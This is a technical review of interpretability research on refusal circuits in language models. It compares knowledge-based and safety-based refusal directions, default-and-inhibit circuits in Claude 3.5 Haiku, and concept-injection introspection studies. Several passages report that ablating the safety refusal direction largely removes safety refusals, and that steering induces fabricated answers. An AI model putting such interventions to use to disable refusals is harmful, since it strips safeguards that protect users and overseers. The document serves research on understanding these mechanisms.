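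A better experiment would leave the refusal features intact. Researchers could repeat the Batkin and Jordan comparison with a harmful request and a similar harmless one, looking for negative inputs to the refusal features. They could then set the inhibiting features to zero and see whether the refusal features become active. The request for an advertisement for bleach alone would be a good first test, because it differs from the refused request by only one ingredient.

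## What knowledge refusals and safety refusals share

In Haiku, declining a question about Michael Batkin and refusing to write the bleach-and-ammonia advertisement seem to depend on different circuits. The first looks at least partly like a default that can be suppressed, and the second looks like a triggered response. Both produce an apology that begins with "I", so the two circuits could still converge before the output. Several studies from 2026 looked for this convergence in open models, mostly by computing a direction for each kind of refusal and measuring the angle between them.

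### Prompts matched in sets of four

The usual test prompts for the two kinds of refusal differ in topic and wording, which makes them hard to compare. Son, Kim and colleagues, in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided much of this problem with sets of four prompts that share a template. In one example, every prompt asks how to find a phone number:

| Prompt | Whose phone number | Expected reply |
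|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusal | A character in a novel | Declines |
| Knowledge control | The Library of Congress | Answers |
| Safety refusal | A named neighbour | Declines |
| Safety control | The management office of the user's building | Answers |

269 sets passed automated checks, and the researchers kept the 213 in which all six models declined both refusal prompts and answered both controls. The models were the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a copy of each that the researchers finetuned further on both kinds of refusal.

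They computed the directions by averaging differences in activations, the method Arditi and colleagues used for the original refusal direction. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ on the last token of prompt $x$, then

$$d_\ell^{K} = \frac{1}{213}\sum_i \big[h_\ell(x_i^{KR}) - h_\ell(x_i^{KC})\big], \qquad d_\ell^{S} = \frac{1}{213}\sum_i \big[h_\ell(x_i^{SR}) - h_\ell(x_i^{SC})\big].$$

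$KR$ and $SR$ are the knowledge and safety prompts that the models decline, and $KC$ and $SC$ are their controls.

The cosine between $d^K$ and $d^S$ peaks between a quarter and halfway through each model, at 0.699 to 0.794. That is an angle of about 37° to 46°, whereas two random directions would be almost perpendicular. Two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, had similar peaks of 0.781 and 0.721. The extra finetuning slightly lowered the peak in all three families (from 0.794 to 0.745 in Llama), so it didn't create the overlap.

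Subtracting the controls removes most of what comes from the template, but not other differences that both pairs share. In the phone-number example, both refused prompts are about a person and both controls are about an organisation. The instructions for generating controls encouraged this by recommending public institutions for both kinds. Each direction could therefore contain a component for "a person rather than an institution" that is unrelated to declining.

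Son and colleagues' evidence doesn't rule out shared templates as the explanation for the similarity between the two kinds of refused prompt, although they argue that it does. If templates produced all the similarity, the controls' activations would be at least as similar as those of the refused prompts, and they were (0.938 against 0.898 in Llama). The mistake matters little for the directions, since the subtraction removes most of the template's effect.

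### The shared part restates the cosine

The study also splits each direction into a shared part and a part specific to one kind of refusal. The shared part has length 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39. Both figures follow directly from the cosine, so they are not further evidence of a large overlap.

The researchers first scale $d^K$ and $d^S$ to length 1. They then define the common direction as the bisector, which lies halfway between the two. If the angle between them is $\theta$, each is at an angle of $\theta/2$ to the bisector, so

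$$\text{shared} = \cos\frac{\theta}{2} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}}, \qquad \text{specific} = \sin\frac{\theta}{2} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\cos\theta}{2}}.$$

| $\cos\theta$ | Shared part | Specific part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.794 (highest peak) | 0.947 | 0.321 |
| 0.699 (lowest peak) | 0.922 | 0.388 |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 0.707 | 0.707 |

The first two rows reproduce the reported ranges, so the split adds no independent evidence. The last row shows that even two unrelated directions would have a shared part of 0.71, so a shared part of 0.92 indicates less overlap than it seems to.

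A classifier trained on activations to separate all refused prompts from all controls beat a version trained on shuffled labels by about 0.45 AUROC, while one trained to separate knowledge refusals from safety refusals beat its shuffled version by only about 0.11. The activations therefore distinguish refused prompts from answered ones much better than they distinguish the two kinds of refusal. Part of the first result could again come from the contrast between people and institutions.

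### Uneven transfer between the two kinds

Son and colleagues also trained a classifier on one kind of refusal and tested it on the other, at the layer where the directions were most aligned. Chance is 50%:

| Trained on | Accuracy on knowledge prompts | Accuracy on safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals and controls | 95–96% | 58–63% |
| Safety refusals and controls | 80–86% | 82–86% |

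They conclude that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared component, while knowledge refusals contain more that is specific to them. A single shared direction could produce the same result, though, because a classifier has a threshold as well as a direction. Suppose the prompts have these positions along one shared direction:

- knowledge controls at 0 and knowledge refusals at 10
- safety controls at 6 and safety refusals at 8

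A classifier trained on the knowledge prompts would have a threshold near 5. It would label every safety prompt a refusal and score 50%, even though the direction ranks the safety prompts perfectly. A classifier trained on the safety prompts would have a threshold near 7 and score 100% on the knowledge prompts. Reporting AUROC for these transfers would help show whether the directions differ, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

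Knowledge refusals may also be easier to distinguish from their controls. In four of the six models, the safety classifier did slightly better on knowledge prompts than on new safety prompts.

The response may not yet be determined at the aligned layers. All six models decline every refused prompt in the set and answer every control, yet classifiers at these layers get 14–18% of the safety prompts wrong. A clear decision to decline should be easier to detect, though the small training set may explain some of the errors.

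### Where the two kinds diverge

Son and colleagues describe a model as first selecting refusal and then representing the reason for it in the last layers. To find where the reasons separate, they isolated the part of the last-layer knowledge direction that is specific to knowledge refusals. They then measured the components of $d^K$ and $d^S$ along this part at every layer. Both components stayed near zero through most of the network, but near the end the component of $d^K$ became positive and that of $d^S$ became negative.

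The opposite signs at the last layer are guaranteed, because removing the bisector from two vectors of equal length leaves exact opposites. The gap was still concentrated in later layers when the researchers repeated the measurement with reference directions from other layers, which is a better test. But they didn't rescale $d^K$ and $d^S$ for this measurement, so the gap would also widen if both simply grew longer with depth.

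In the finetuned Llama, the direction common to knowledge and safety refusals promotes "sorry" and "regret" at the last layer and suppresses "yes" and "sure". The difference between the knowledge and safety directions separates words such as "Based" and "presently" on the knowledge side from "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side. In the finetuned Llama and Qwen models, the attention heads that contribute most to the common direction are all in the last fifth of the network. The common direction therefore seems to come from late components that produce an apology whatever the reason for it, rather than from an early commitment to refuse. In Gemma, by contrast, the main heads are spread between 12% and 60% of the way through the network.

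Steering gives some evidence that the directions affect behaviour. Adding either direction to the control prompts raised refusals a lot in the finetuned Llama, moderately in Qwen and only a little in Gemma. In one printed example, adding just the specific part of a direction changed the reason the model gave. The researchers never subtracted a direction from a prompt that the models declined, so the experiments show that either direction can cause a refusal, but not that ordinary refusals depend on what the two directions share.

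### Changing one slot in a prompt

Itai and colleagues ran experiments in both directions, covering three reasons for declining: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request conflicts with human values. The prompts in each pair share a template and differ only in the slot that gives the reason. For human values, one prompt is a request for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door, and the other is for one on drafting a weekly meal plan.

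Each direction was computed from 64 pairs and tested on 128 others, mainly in Qwen3-4B and also in Llama 3.2 3B. Directions from these pairs changed behaviour more than directions computed from unrelated datasets, and random directions had no clear effect. The strongest effects came from the middle layers.

Steering Qwen3-4B with the ambiguity direction also changed how often it declined questions about invented entities, but not how often it declined harmful requests. Steering with the missing-knowledge direction or the human-values direction affected all three kinds of refusal. Qwen already declined every harmful request before steering, so only subtracting a direction could show an effect on those refusals.

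The angles are much wider than in the sets of four. At the layers where each direction worked best, the cosine was 0.190 (about 79°) between missing knowledge and human values, and 0.092 between ambiguity and human values. The half-angle formula gives a shared part of 0.77 for a cosine of 0.190, not far above the 0.71 for perpendicular directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* warns that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent when researchers intervene on them, and the results in Qwen are consistent with this.

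In one example, subtracting the human-values direction turned a knowledge refusal into a made-up answer. Qwen3-4B normally didn't recall Susie Trenton, the invented film character, and didn't name an actor. With the direction subtracted, it wrote that she was one of the main characters and named an actress, Emily Lacey, who doesn't exist.

After the intervention, the model's reasoning treated the character as familiar. If the direction controlled only the final decision to decline, we might expect the reasoning to stay the same and the model to guess at the end. The direction may therefore also influence recognition. Alternatively, the intervention may have pushed the model towards answering, and the model may have produced reasoning to match. We can't tell which from one example.

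### Removing the safety direction

One direct way to test whether the two kinds of refusal share a step is to remove what one depends on and see whether the other still occurs. Aaliyan (2026), in *Two Refusals or One?*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B. He first used contrasting pairs of prompts to compute one direction for safety refusals and another for epistemic abstention. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. The layers that best represented each kind of refusal were at different depths.

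In the most effective setting, removing the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%. Knowledge refusals went from 82% to 88%, which was not a statistically significant change. If both kinds of refusal depended on that direction, knowledge refusals should have fallen too.

This is fairly strong evidence against a single dominant refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B, but the two kinds of refusal could still share a smaller step. Even at the highest cosine, only about 3% of the epistemic direction's squared length ($0.183^2$) lies along the safety direction, so removing the safety direction would leave the epistemic direction nearly intact. Removing the epistemic direction had only a weak effect, although a classifier could separate the epistemic prompts perfectly. Knowledge refusals in this model may therefore depend on several directions, some of which could overlap with safety refusals.

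The result also appears to conflict with the Qwen3-4B result, where subtracting the human-values direction weakened knowledge refusals. But the models differ, and subtraction, unlike removal, can push the activation along a direction below zero and so actively favour answering. That extra push may have stopped Qwen from declining, even if its ordinary knowledge refusals didn't depend on the human-values direction.

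### Why the cosines disagree

Differences between models can't explain the range of cosines, because two of the studies used Gemma 2 9B and got very different values:

| Study | Model | Prompts compared with harmful requests | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Invented or unverifiable targets | 0.71 (peak layer) |
| Aaliyan | Gemma 2 9B | Questions beyond the model's knowledge | 0.12 (top safety layer) |
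| Son and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Invented or unverifiable targets | 0.79 (peak layer) |
| Aaliyan | Llama 3.1 8B | Questions beyond the model's knowledge | 0.05 (mean over layers) |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Invented entities | 0.19 (most effective layers) |

Choosing the layer with the highest cosine raises the figures from the sets of four, but this can't explain the whole gap, because the highest cosine at any layer in Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.18. The prompts, including the controls, probably explain much of the rest.

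*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the controls matter. The researchers computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those for hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities, but none specifically for unfamiliar names. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to zero. For ten of the 11 kinds, the researchers used the same pool of harmless prompts as the control, subtracting the activations on those prompts.

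A shared pool can produce cosines of this size by itself. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the average activations on two kinds of refused prompt, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the averages on their controls, all measured from a common baseline. Suppose each has length 1 and the refused averages are perpendicular to the control averages. Then

$$\cos(r_1 - c_1,\; r_2 - c_2) = \frac{r_1\cdot r_2 + c_1\cdot c_2}{2}.$$

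If both kinds of refusal use the same controls, $c_1\cdot c_2 = 1$. The cosine is then 0.5 even when the refused prompts have nothing in common ($r_1\cdot r_2 = 0$). Real activations won't satisfy these assumptions exactly, but typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 are weak evidence that the refusals overlap.

By the same formula, similar controls can't explain all of the overlap in the sets of four. Even if their two kinds of control had identical averages, cosines of 0.699 to 0.794 would require $r_1\cdot r_2$ to be about 0.40 to 0.59. The refused prompts could still resemble each other for reasons other than refusal, such as asking about people.

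Topic and format can also inflate the cosine between two directions. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) studied questions that formal rules make impossible to answer, such as the value of $\cot(-540^\circ)$, which is undefined. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the cosine between a direction for impossibility and one for safety refusal averaged 0.240, but it reached 0.781 in one case. On average, 81% of the cosine's size came from the main ways answerable prompts differ from one another, such as topic and format. Removing those variations from the impossibility direction lowered the average cosine to 0.087.

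These questions differ from unfamiliar names because the models almost never used ordinary refusal language for them, and instead either answered or pointed out that the question was invalid. The warning about topic and format also applies less to the sets of four, because their closely matched controls already remove much of that variation. Kazei found a similar problem in Qwen3-1.7B, where an average difference picked up the topic and date of the questions.

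### Evidence for a common push to decline

Joad and colleagues' interventions are better evidence of a common component than their cosines. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal reversed 81% of refusals in Gemma, 87% in Qwen and 70% in Llama. In Gemma, removing the direction for any single kind reversed at most 14%. Mixing the prompts presumably averages out their topics and leaves more of what the refusals have in common.

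Adding any one of the 11 directions to Gemma at high strength made it decline at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones, so the directions have almost the same effect on whether it declines. This is less informative than the removal result, because we can learn little about what normally controls a model's refusals when it declines nearly everything.

The directions did affect the reasons the model gave. Gemma attributed all its refusals of harmful prompts to its limitations with the direction for tasks beyond its abilities, and to safety or ethics with the direction for general safety violations. A shared signal to decline, combined with separate signals for the reason, would explain this pattern well.

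### A shared final step without a shared default

A common push to decline can be the last step of two otherwise separate circuits. Using the earlier symbols, suppose that

$$r_K = \max(0,\; b_K + uU - wK), \qquad r_S = \max(0,\; b_S + vH), \qquad D = r_K + r_S.$$

Here $r_K$ is the push toward refusal from missing knowledge, $r_S$ is the push toward refusal from harm, and $D$ is a shared signal that produces the apology. $U$ and $K$ are the "unknown" and "known" signals, and $H$ is the harm signal. The model declines when $D$ is stronger than the signal for its best answer.

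Both kinds of refusal raise $D$, so a direction computed from either kind will contain some of $D$. This overlap is enough to give the two directions a positive cosine, let classifiers trained on one kind partly transfer to the other, and make steering affect both. Yet $b_K$ can be above zero while $b_S$ is zero, in which case the model declines by default when a name is unfamiliar, but its refusal of harmful requests is a triggered response. The evidence from Haiku leans towards this combination.

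If the two kinds also shared a default and an inhibitor, a single sum would be enough:

$$D = \max(0,\; b + uU + vH - wK)$$

Recognising a name would now weaken the push to decline whatever had caused it. The two arrangements make the same predictions for most of the experiments above and differ on one that none of these studies ran cleanly:

| Intervention | Shared final step only | Shared default and inhibitor |
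|---|---|---|
| Remove $D$ | Both kinds of refusal fall | Both kinds of refusal fall |
| Add $D$ to a harmless request | The model may decline | The model may decline |
| Add $K$ to a question about an unknown name | Push to decline falls | Push to decline falls |
| Raise $K$ further on a harmful request about something familiar | No change | Push to decline falls |

The last row matters most. Its request must concern something familiar, so that recognition has already reduced $r_K$ to zero. On an unfamiliar subject, $r_K$ could be above zero, and raising $K$ would then lower $D$ even if the two circuits shared only their final step. In Haiku, researchers could amplify the known-answer features on a suitable request, since this prevented most refusals on the Batkin prompt.

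Researchers would need to measure the activity of the refusal features or the logit of the apology, because counting refusals could miss the effect when the harm signal is strong. With $b=1$, $v=3$ and $w=1$, raising $K$ from 1 to 2 on a harmful request lowers $D$ only from 3 to 2, and the model would probably still decline.

Only Anthropic can run this test on Haiku, but other researchers could run a similar one on Gemma 2 2B, where Che and Li's average familiarity direction affects knowledge refusals. They could push activations along that direction above the usual "known" level on harmful requests about familiar things, to see whether familiarity weakens safety refusals too.

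The experiment by Itai and colleagues comes close to this. Subtracting their missing-knowledge direction should make an entity look more familiar, and steering with that direction affected responses to harmful requests. But they computed the direction at the last token of the prompt, where the activations may already encode that the model will decline. The direction could therefore contain $D$ as well as $U$ and $K$, and subtracting it could weaken safety refusals through $D$ alone. Changing familiarity only on the tokens of the name, and in an earlier layer, would reduce this problem.

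A drop in safety refusals would be evidence that the two kinds of refusal share an inhibitor, but not that they share a default. Recognition could suppress $D$ directly even if only harm activated $r_S$. To establish a shared default, a study would also have to find one constant source that keeps both kinds of refusal partly active on ordinary requests. Haiku's dialogue features are a candidate because they contribute to both kinds. But an assistant's other behaviours probably depend on the dialogue format too, and no study has shown that these features keep safety-refusal features active when a request is harmless.

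## A default "no" when models are asked about their internal states

When researchers ask a chat model whether it notices anything unusual in its own activations, it nearly always says no. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces this answer to a default-and-inhibit circuit in which the "no" is active unless internal evidence suppresses it.

### The injection experiment

Jack Lindsey (2025) introduced the task in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. On injection trials, he adds the direction for a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. On 100 trials without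 an injection, no production model reported one.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* moved the task to an open model, Gemma 3 27B. To inject the concept of bread, the researchers took the activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for 100 unrelated nouns, and added four times the result at layer 37 of 62. Across 500 concepts, Gemma reported an injection on 38% of injection trials and on none of the control trials. The detection rate varied by concept, from 100% for garlic and 97% for trees to 0% for silk and mirrors.

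The zero false-alarm rate holds for prompts that number the trials from 1 to 10. Some higher numbers produce false reports, and "Trial 30" reliably makes Gemma claim to detect apples.

Adding a "bread" direction makes the model more likely to say "bread", so its ability to name the concept needs little explanation. The study focuses on detection because it is less obvious why the same direction would make the model say it noticed something.

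### Gates and evidence carriers

The researchers used transcoders to find features that favour a negative answer. They scored each feature $f$ by its direct effect on the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits:

$$s_f = a_f\; d_f\cdot(u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})$$

Here $a_f$ is the feature's activation, $d_f$ is the direction it writes, and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the output directions for the two words. The 200 features with the most negative scores are the candidate "gates", and they lie in layers 45 to 61. Many are most active when nothing has been injected. Their activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract the concept's direction.

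A gate can't produce this pattern by reading the injected direction itself, because if adding the direction lowered the gate's input, subtracting it would raise the input. Something upstream has to respond to each side separately. In a simplified version with two upstream features, one for each sign of the injection strength $\alpha$, the gate's activation is

$$g = \max\big(0,\; b - w[\max(0,\alpha) + \max(0,-\alpha)]\big) = \max(0,\; b - w|\alpha|).$$

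The constant $b$ is the default push towards "no", and $w$ sets how strongly the upstream features inhibit it.

In Gemma, hundreds of thousands of features, called "evidence carriers", have this upstream role. They are most common in layer 38, just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger, and its output points against the direction that the main gates respond to. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to many concepts and are normally active on interjections and informal transitions.

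### Switching the gates on and off

"Ablation" has an unusual meaning in this study. The researchers reset a feature to its value on a trial without an injection, instead of setting it to zero. Since an injection suppresses the gates, "ablating" them switches them back on. In the reverse experiment, the researchers gave features on control trials the values they have during an injection, which turns the gates down. The table shows how often Gemma reported an injection:

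| Features changed | Injection trials, features reset | Control trials, features given injection values |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 gates | Fell from 39.5% to 10.1% | Rose to at most 25.1% |
| About 441,000 evidence carriers | Fell from 38.6% to 13.8% | Rose to about 10.5% |
| Up to 200 features that most favour "Yes" | Little change | Stayed near zero |

Judging by the last row, Gemma apparently reports an injection mainly because the push towards "no" weakens. If the injection triggered a "yes", the features that promote "Yes" should matter, but they don't seem to.

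The evidence about the carriers is harder to interpret. Resetting all of them roughly doubled the activation of the most important gate, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. Some of this increase is expected, because the researchers chose features whose outputs oppose the gates. Resetting 441,000 features could also remove much of the injected signal. When the researchers forced Gemma to name the concept, resetting the carriers cut its accuracy from 57.7% to 38.3%, so some of the signal was lost but much remained.

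In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar two-part mechanism in Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B without using transcoders. They injected a concept at one of ten token positions and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Copying the outputs of 32 attention heads from an injected run into a clean run made the models report positions more often. Copying those heads' outputs from a clean run into an injected run made the models answer "none" more often, even when later heads still supplied the location.

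This is good evidence for a gate, but it can't show whether "none" is a suppressed default. Comparing a known name with an unknown one has the same limitation. The heads may also be specific to this task, since *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that ablating whole attention layers in Gemma 3 27B hardly affected detection.

### Where the default comes from

Base Gemma 3 27B has no default "no" on this task. It reported an injection on 42% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials, so it couldn't tell them apart. The gate pattern is also much weaker in the base model. The researchers analyzed both models with transcoders trained on the chat model, which may exaggerate the contrast, but the models also differed in a test that doesn't depend on transcoders. Resetting the MLP in layer 45 cut detection in the chat model from 39.0% to 24.2%, while no single component stood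 out in the base model.

OLMo 3.1 32B, which has a public version from each training stage, shows when the change happens. After finetuning on example responses, the model still made many false reports. These fell to about zero only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The researchers then repeated this stage with 5,000 pairs of responses and measured the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate:

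| Training | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO without safety data | +11.5 |
| DPO on maths data only | +7.8 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Finetuning on the preferred responses only | −13.5 |

The results for maths data suggest that the default "no" can't come entirely from developers training models to deny having thoughts. Preference training might make a model more reluctant to affirm doubtful claims in general, but this is speculative, and the study doesn't identify the mechanism.

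### Comparison with Haiku's circuit

This task suits the four tests for a default-and-inhibit circuit unusually well because the researchers know that control trials contain no injection to detect.

| Test | Haiku's "can't answer" features | Gemma's gates |
|---|---|---|
| Push without evidence | Direct link from dialogue features, but no measurement on neutral prompts | Many gates peak without an injection, and the model reported none on control trials |
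| Inhibitory link | Negative edges in the graph | Negative weights, and the main gate's activity doubles when carriers are reset |
| Response returns after removing the inhibitor | Weakly, at −20×, and without the usual apology | Mostly, with carriers at their no-injection values |
| Response disappears after adding the inhibitor | Refusal falls from 99.7% to 9%, at +5× | Gemma reports an injection on only about 10.5% of control trials |

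The evidence for a suppressed default is stronger in Gemma than in Haiku. The Gemma study mostly kept features at values that occur during the task and tested the gates on 100 concepts, while the Haiku study relied on a few prompts. But the injection in the Gemma study is artificial, whereas Haiku's inhibitor responds to ordinary names.

Haiku has the better result on the last test, and the source of its default is also clearer. The Gemma study doesn't establish whether the dialogue format, the wording of the question or something else drives the gates.

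### The refusal direction and the "no"

Removing the refusal direction makes Gemma much more likely to report an injection. At half the usual injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Removing the direction also improved discrimination in four other models, each by at least 15 points at best, while removing random directions mostly didn't help.

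The researchers computed this direction from harmful and harmless instructions, so safety refusals and denials of internal states must have something in common. They don't seem to share the gates, which kept their usual pattern after the researchers removed the refusal direction. Gemma also still reported nothing on about 93% of control trials. Plausibly, refusal adds a second push towards "no" to the output in both cases, separate from the default. The gates may be only partly suppressed on many injection trials, and the extra push is then enough to keep the answer negative.

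Other interventions that weaken denial have similar effects. Training Gemma to affirm that it has something like internal states raised detection and kept false alarms near zero. Adding one trained vector to every prompt raised detection by 75 points on new concepts, with no false alarms, so many failures were probably close to the threshold. But with this vector, Gemma recognised text that researchers had inserted into its replies less often (16%, down from 36%), so the vector doesn't seem to improve self-knowledge in general.

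Frank commented that Gemma's gates have the opposite polarity to the refusal gate he had found, which is silent until harmful content arrives.

### Whether the default concerns internal states at all

The gates' behaviour on ordinary text suggests that the default "no" may apply to yes-or-no questions in general, not specifically to introspection. The most important gate is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "I can't say no" or a list of questions with the answer "No". Another is active before the "no" in "look no further" and "to no avail". Some evidence carriers are active before "yes".

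This reading is more likely because the researchers chose gates that push the output towards "No". They also measured the gates at the last token before the reply, where activations may already encode the next word, as with Kazei's "As" feature in Qwen3-1.7B.

A post titled *Introspection or entropy?* takes the argument further. It reports that injections in 14 open models also made "yes" more likely on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" The average shift was about the same as for the detection question, although individual models differed a lot in both directions. When the usual answer was "yes", as for "Is the Earth round?", injections often pushed towards "no". The post concludes that an injection mostly makes the model less certain, shrinking the gap between the two logits:

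$$\Delta_{\text{injected}} = c\,\Delta, \qquad 0 \le c < 1$$

where $\Delta$ is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit.

Shrinking $\Delta$ alone can't explain Gemma's best results. If $\Delta$ starts at −8, shrinking can bring it up to 0 but never above, so "no" would remain at least as likely as "yes". But Gemma reported an injection at least 90% of the time for 55 of the 500 concepts. The post's averages cover seven layers and five strengths, probably including many settings where detection works poorly. Loss of certainty could still account for some of the weaker detections.

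Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found little sign that injections made Qwen3-235B or Llama 3.1 405B say "yes" to plain questions. Injections did lead to false claims when the questions were closer to the original prompt. At one setting, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands on 29% of trials, and said on 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below its detection rate at that setting, so a tendency to say "yes" to strange questions explains only part of the effect there. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

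Lederman and Mahowald also examined trials in which the models wrongly denied an injection. The ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times its normal level in the middle layers, but it fell in the late layers. *Latent Introspection* reports that the detection signal similarly weakens in late layers. Both results are consistent with late layers overriding earlier evidence to produce a "no", as Gemma's gates would.

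It is also unclear what the evidence carriers detect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in this condition too, and couldn't reliably tell prompting from injection when given the option. The carriers may respond to anything unusual. If so, "introspection" would overstate what the task tests, but a general anomaly signal could still suppress a default.

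The default may also depend on the exact question. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a vision-language model that never reported injections under one prompt. Adding a steering direction made it report them in 80% of trials, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. Under a different prompt, the same direction produced false alarms 83% of the time.

Zou and colleagues' task weakens the yes-or-no explanation somewhat, because the models could still detect injections when the negative answer was "none". But it doesn't show whether Gemma's gates contribute to that answer. A more direct test would be to ask Gemma "Was this a control trial?" and measure the same gates. If they stay active without an injection, the default promotes the word "no". If they become inactive and other features promote "yes", the default is closer to a claim that nothing was injected. *Introspection or entropy?*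 asked its 14 models this question and got inconsistent results, but measured only the output logits.

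## One mechanism, one wiring pattern or look-alikes

Two behaviours that seem to work the same way may use the same parts inside a model, so that changing one also changes the other. They may use different parts in the same arrangement, such as a default and something that inhibits it. Or they may only look alike. For example, a harm signal might trigger one apology while a standing default produces another.

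Experiments can tell these apart. Suppose researchers have found the inhibitor of behaviour A and want to know how behaviour B works in the same model:

| Experiment | Same parts | Different parts, same wiring | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable A's inhibitor | B's default returns too | B doesn't change | B doesn't change |
| Search for an inhibitor of B and disable it | It is the same one as A's | B's default returns | No default returns |

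### A gene and an eye movement

Biology has many examples of different parts with the same wiring. *E. coli* has genes for enzymes that digest lactose, and a repressor protein normally sits on the DNA and blocks those genes. When lactose is available, the cell converts some of it into a related sugar that binds to the repressor. The repressor comes off the DNA, and the cell starts making the enzymes.

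The brain controls eye movements in a similar way. Neurons in part of the substantia nigra fire almost continuously and inhibit the superior colliculus, which directs the eyes. Before some eye movements, neurons in the caudate nucleus briefly silence these substantia nigra neurons, which allows the superior colliculus to trigger the movement. Neuroscientists call this disinhibition.

The repressor and these neurons have almost nothing in common physically, but each is a brake that stays on until something releases it. Haiku's "can't answer" features seem to act as a brake on answering, and the known-answer features release it.

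Because these systems share the same wiring, disabling the part that blocks a response should release that response in each of them. *E. coli* mutants without a working repressor make the enzymes even when there is no lactose. When researchers silence the relevant part of the substantia nigra, monkeys make eye movements they can't hold back. When researchers suppress the "can't answer" features, Haiku names a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

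But we can't infer a circuit's parts from its wiring. The drug that silences those neurons wouldn't affect the bacterial repressor. Similarly, finding Haiku's wiring in another behaviour wouldn't show that steering the known-answer features would affect that behaviour.

Removing inhibition also isn't enough to produce a response. *E. coli* makes large amounts of the enzymes only with help from an activator protein, which works when glucose is scarce. In Haiku, other features have to supply the answer, such as "Basketball" or "Chess".

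### Comparing the circuits

| Behaviour | Model | Source of the default | Inhibitor | Evidence for the inhibitory link | Parts known to be shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusal | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Dialogue features and "unknown name" features | Known-answer features and features for the particular person | Negative edges; amplifying known-answer features prevents most refusals for Batkin | Inhibitor (with the row below); dialogue features (with safety refusal) |
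| Treating a name as unfamiliar | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for names in general | Known-answer features | Negative edges; the same amplification lowers "unknown name" | Inhibitor (with the row above) |
| Entity features and refusal | Gemma 2 2B | Not established | Perhaps a broad familiarity signal | Weak: familiarity lowers refusals, but the known-entity feature has no clear effect at natural values | None established |
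| Safety refusal | Claude 3.5 Haiku and several open models | None shown; harm triggers the refusal | None shown | None | Dialogue features in Haiku; a push to decline in some open models |
| Default "no" about internal states | Gemma 3 27B | Unknown | Evidence carriers | Negative weights; resetting the carriers doubles the main gate's activity | The refusal direction adds to the "no", but the gates work without it |

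The two behaviours with the best evidence for an inhibitory link, knowledge refusal and the default "no", were studied in different models, Haiku and Gemma. A feature in one model can't be the same part as a feature in the other, so comparing the two circuits can't show whether the behaviours share a mechanism. Researchers would have to trace both behaviours in one model. Gemma 3 27B is a good candidate because its weights are public and transcoders exist for it.

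### The case for shared parts

The known-answer features are the clearest example of a shared part, since they inhibit both the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. But those two are stages of the same circuit, so we can't infer much from the example about other behaviours.

The best evidence across behaviours is for a common push to decline, as in Joad and colleagues' removal experiment. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* also found similar alignment between the two kinds of refusal on prompts adapted from XSTest, a benchmark for detecting excessive refusals, so the overlap isn't limited to one set of prompts. These behaviours seem to share a push towards the output, but that isn't evidence of a shared default or inhibitor.

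*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offers one hint of a shared inhibitor. It computes the average difference between concepts whose injection Gemma often detects and concepts it usually misses. The resulting direction promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge" and suppresses "confused" and "ambiguous". A signal that suppresses "I don't know" might look much the same.

The direction also affects detection. Giving often-detected concepts the values that missed concepts have along this direction lowered their detection rate from 66% to 39%, and the reverse swap raised the rate for missed concepts from 9% to 34%. But swapping everything except this direction had nearly as large an effect, so the direction is only part of the signal. Labeling a direction from the words it promotes is also risky. A simple test would be to add this direction while Gemma answers questions about unfamiliar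 names and see whether it declines less often.

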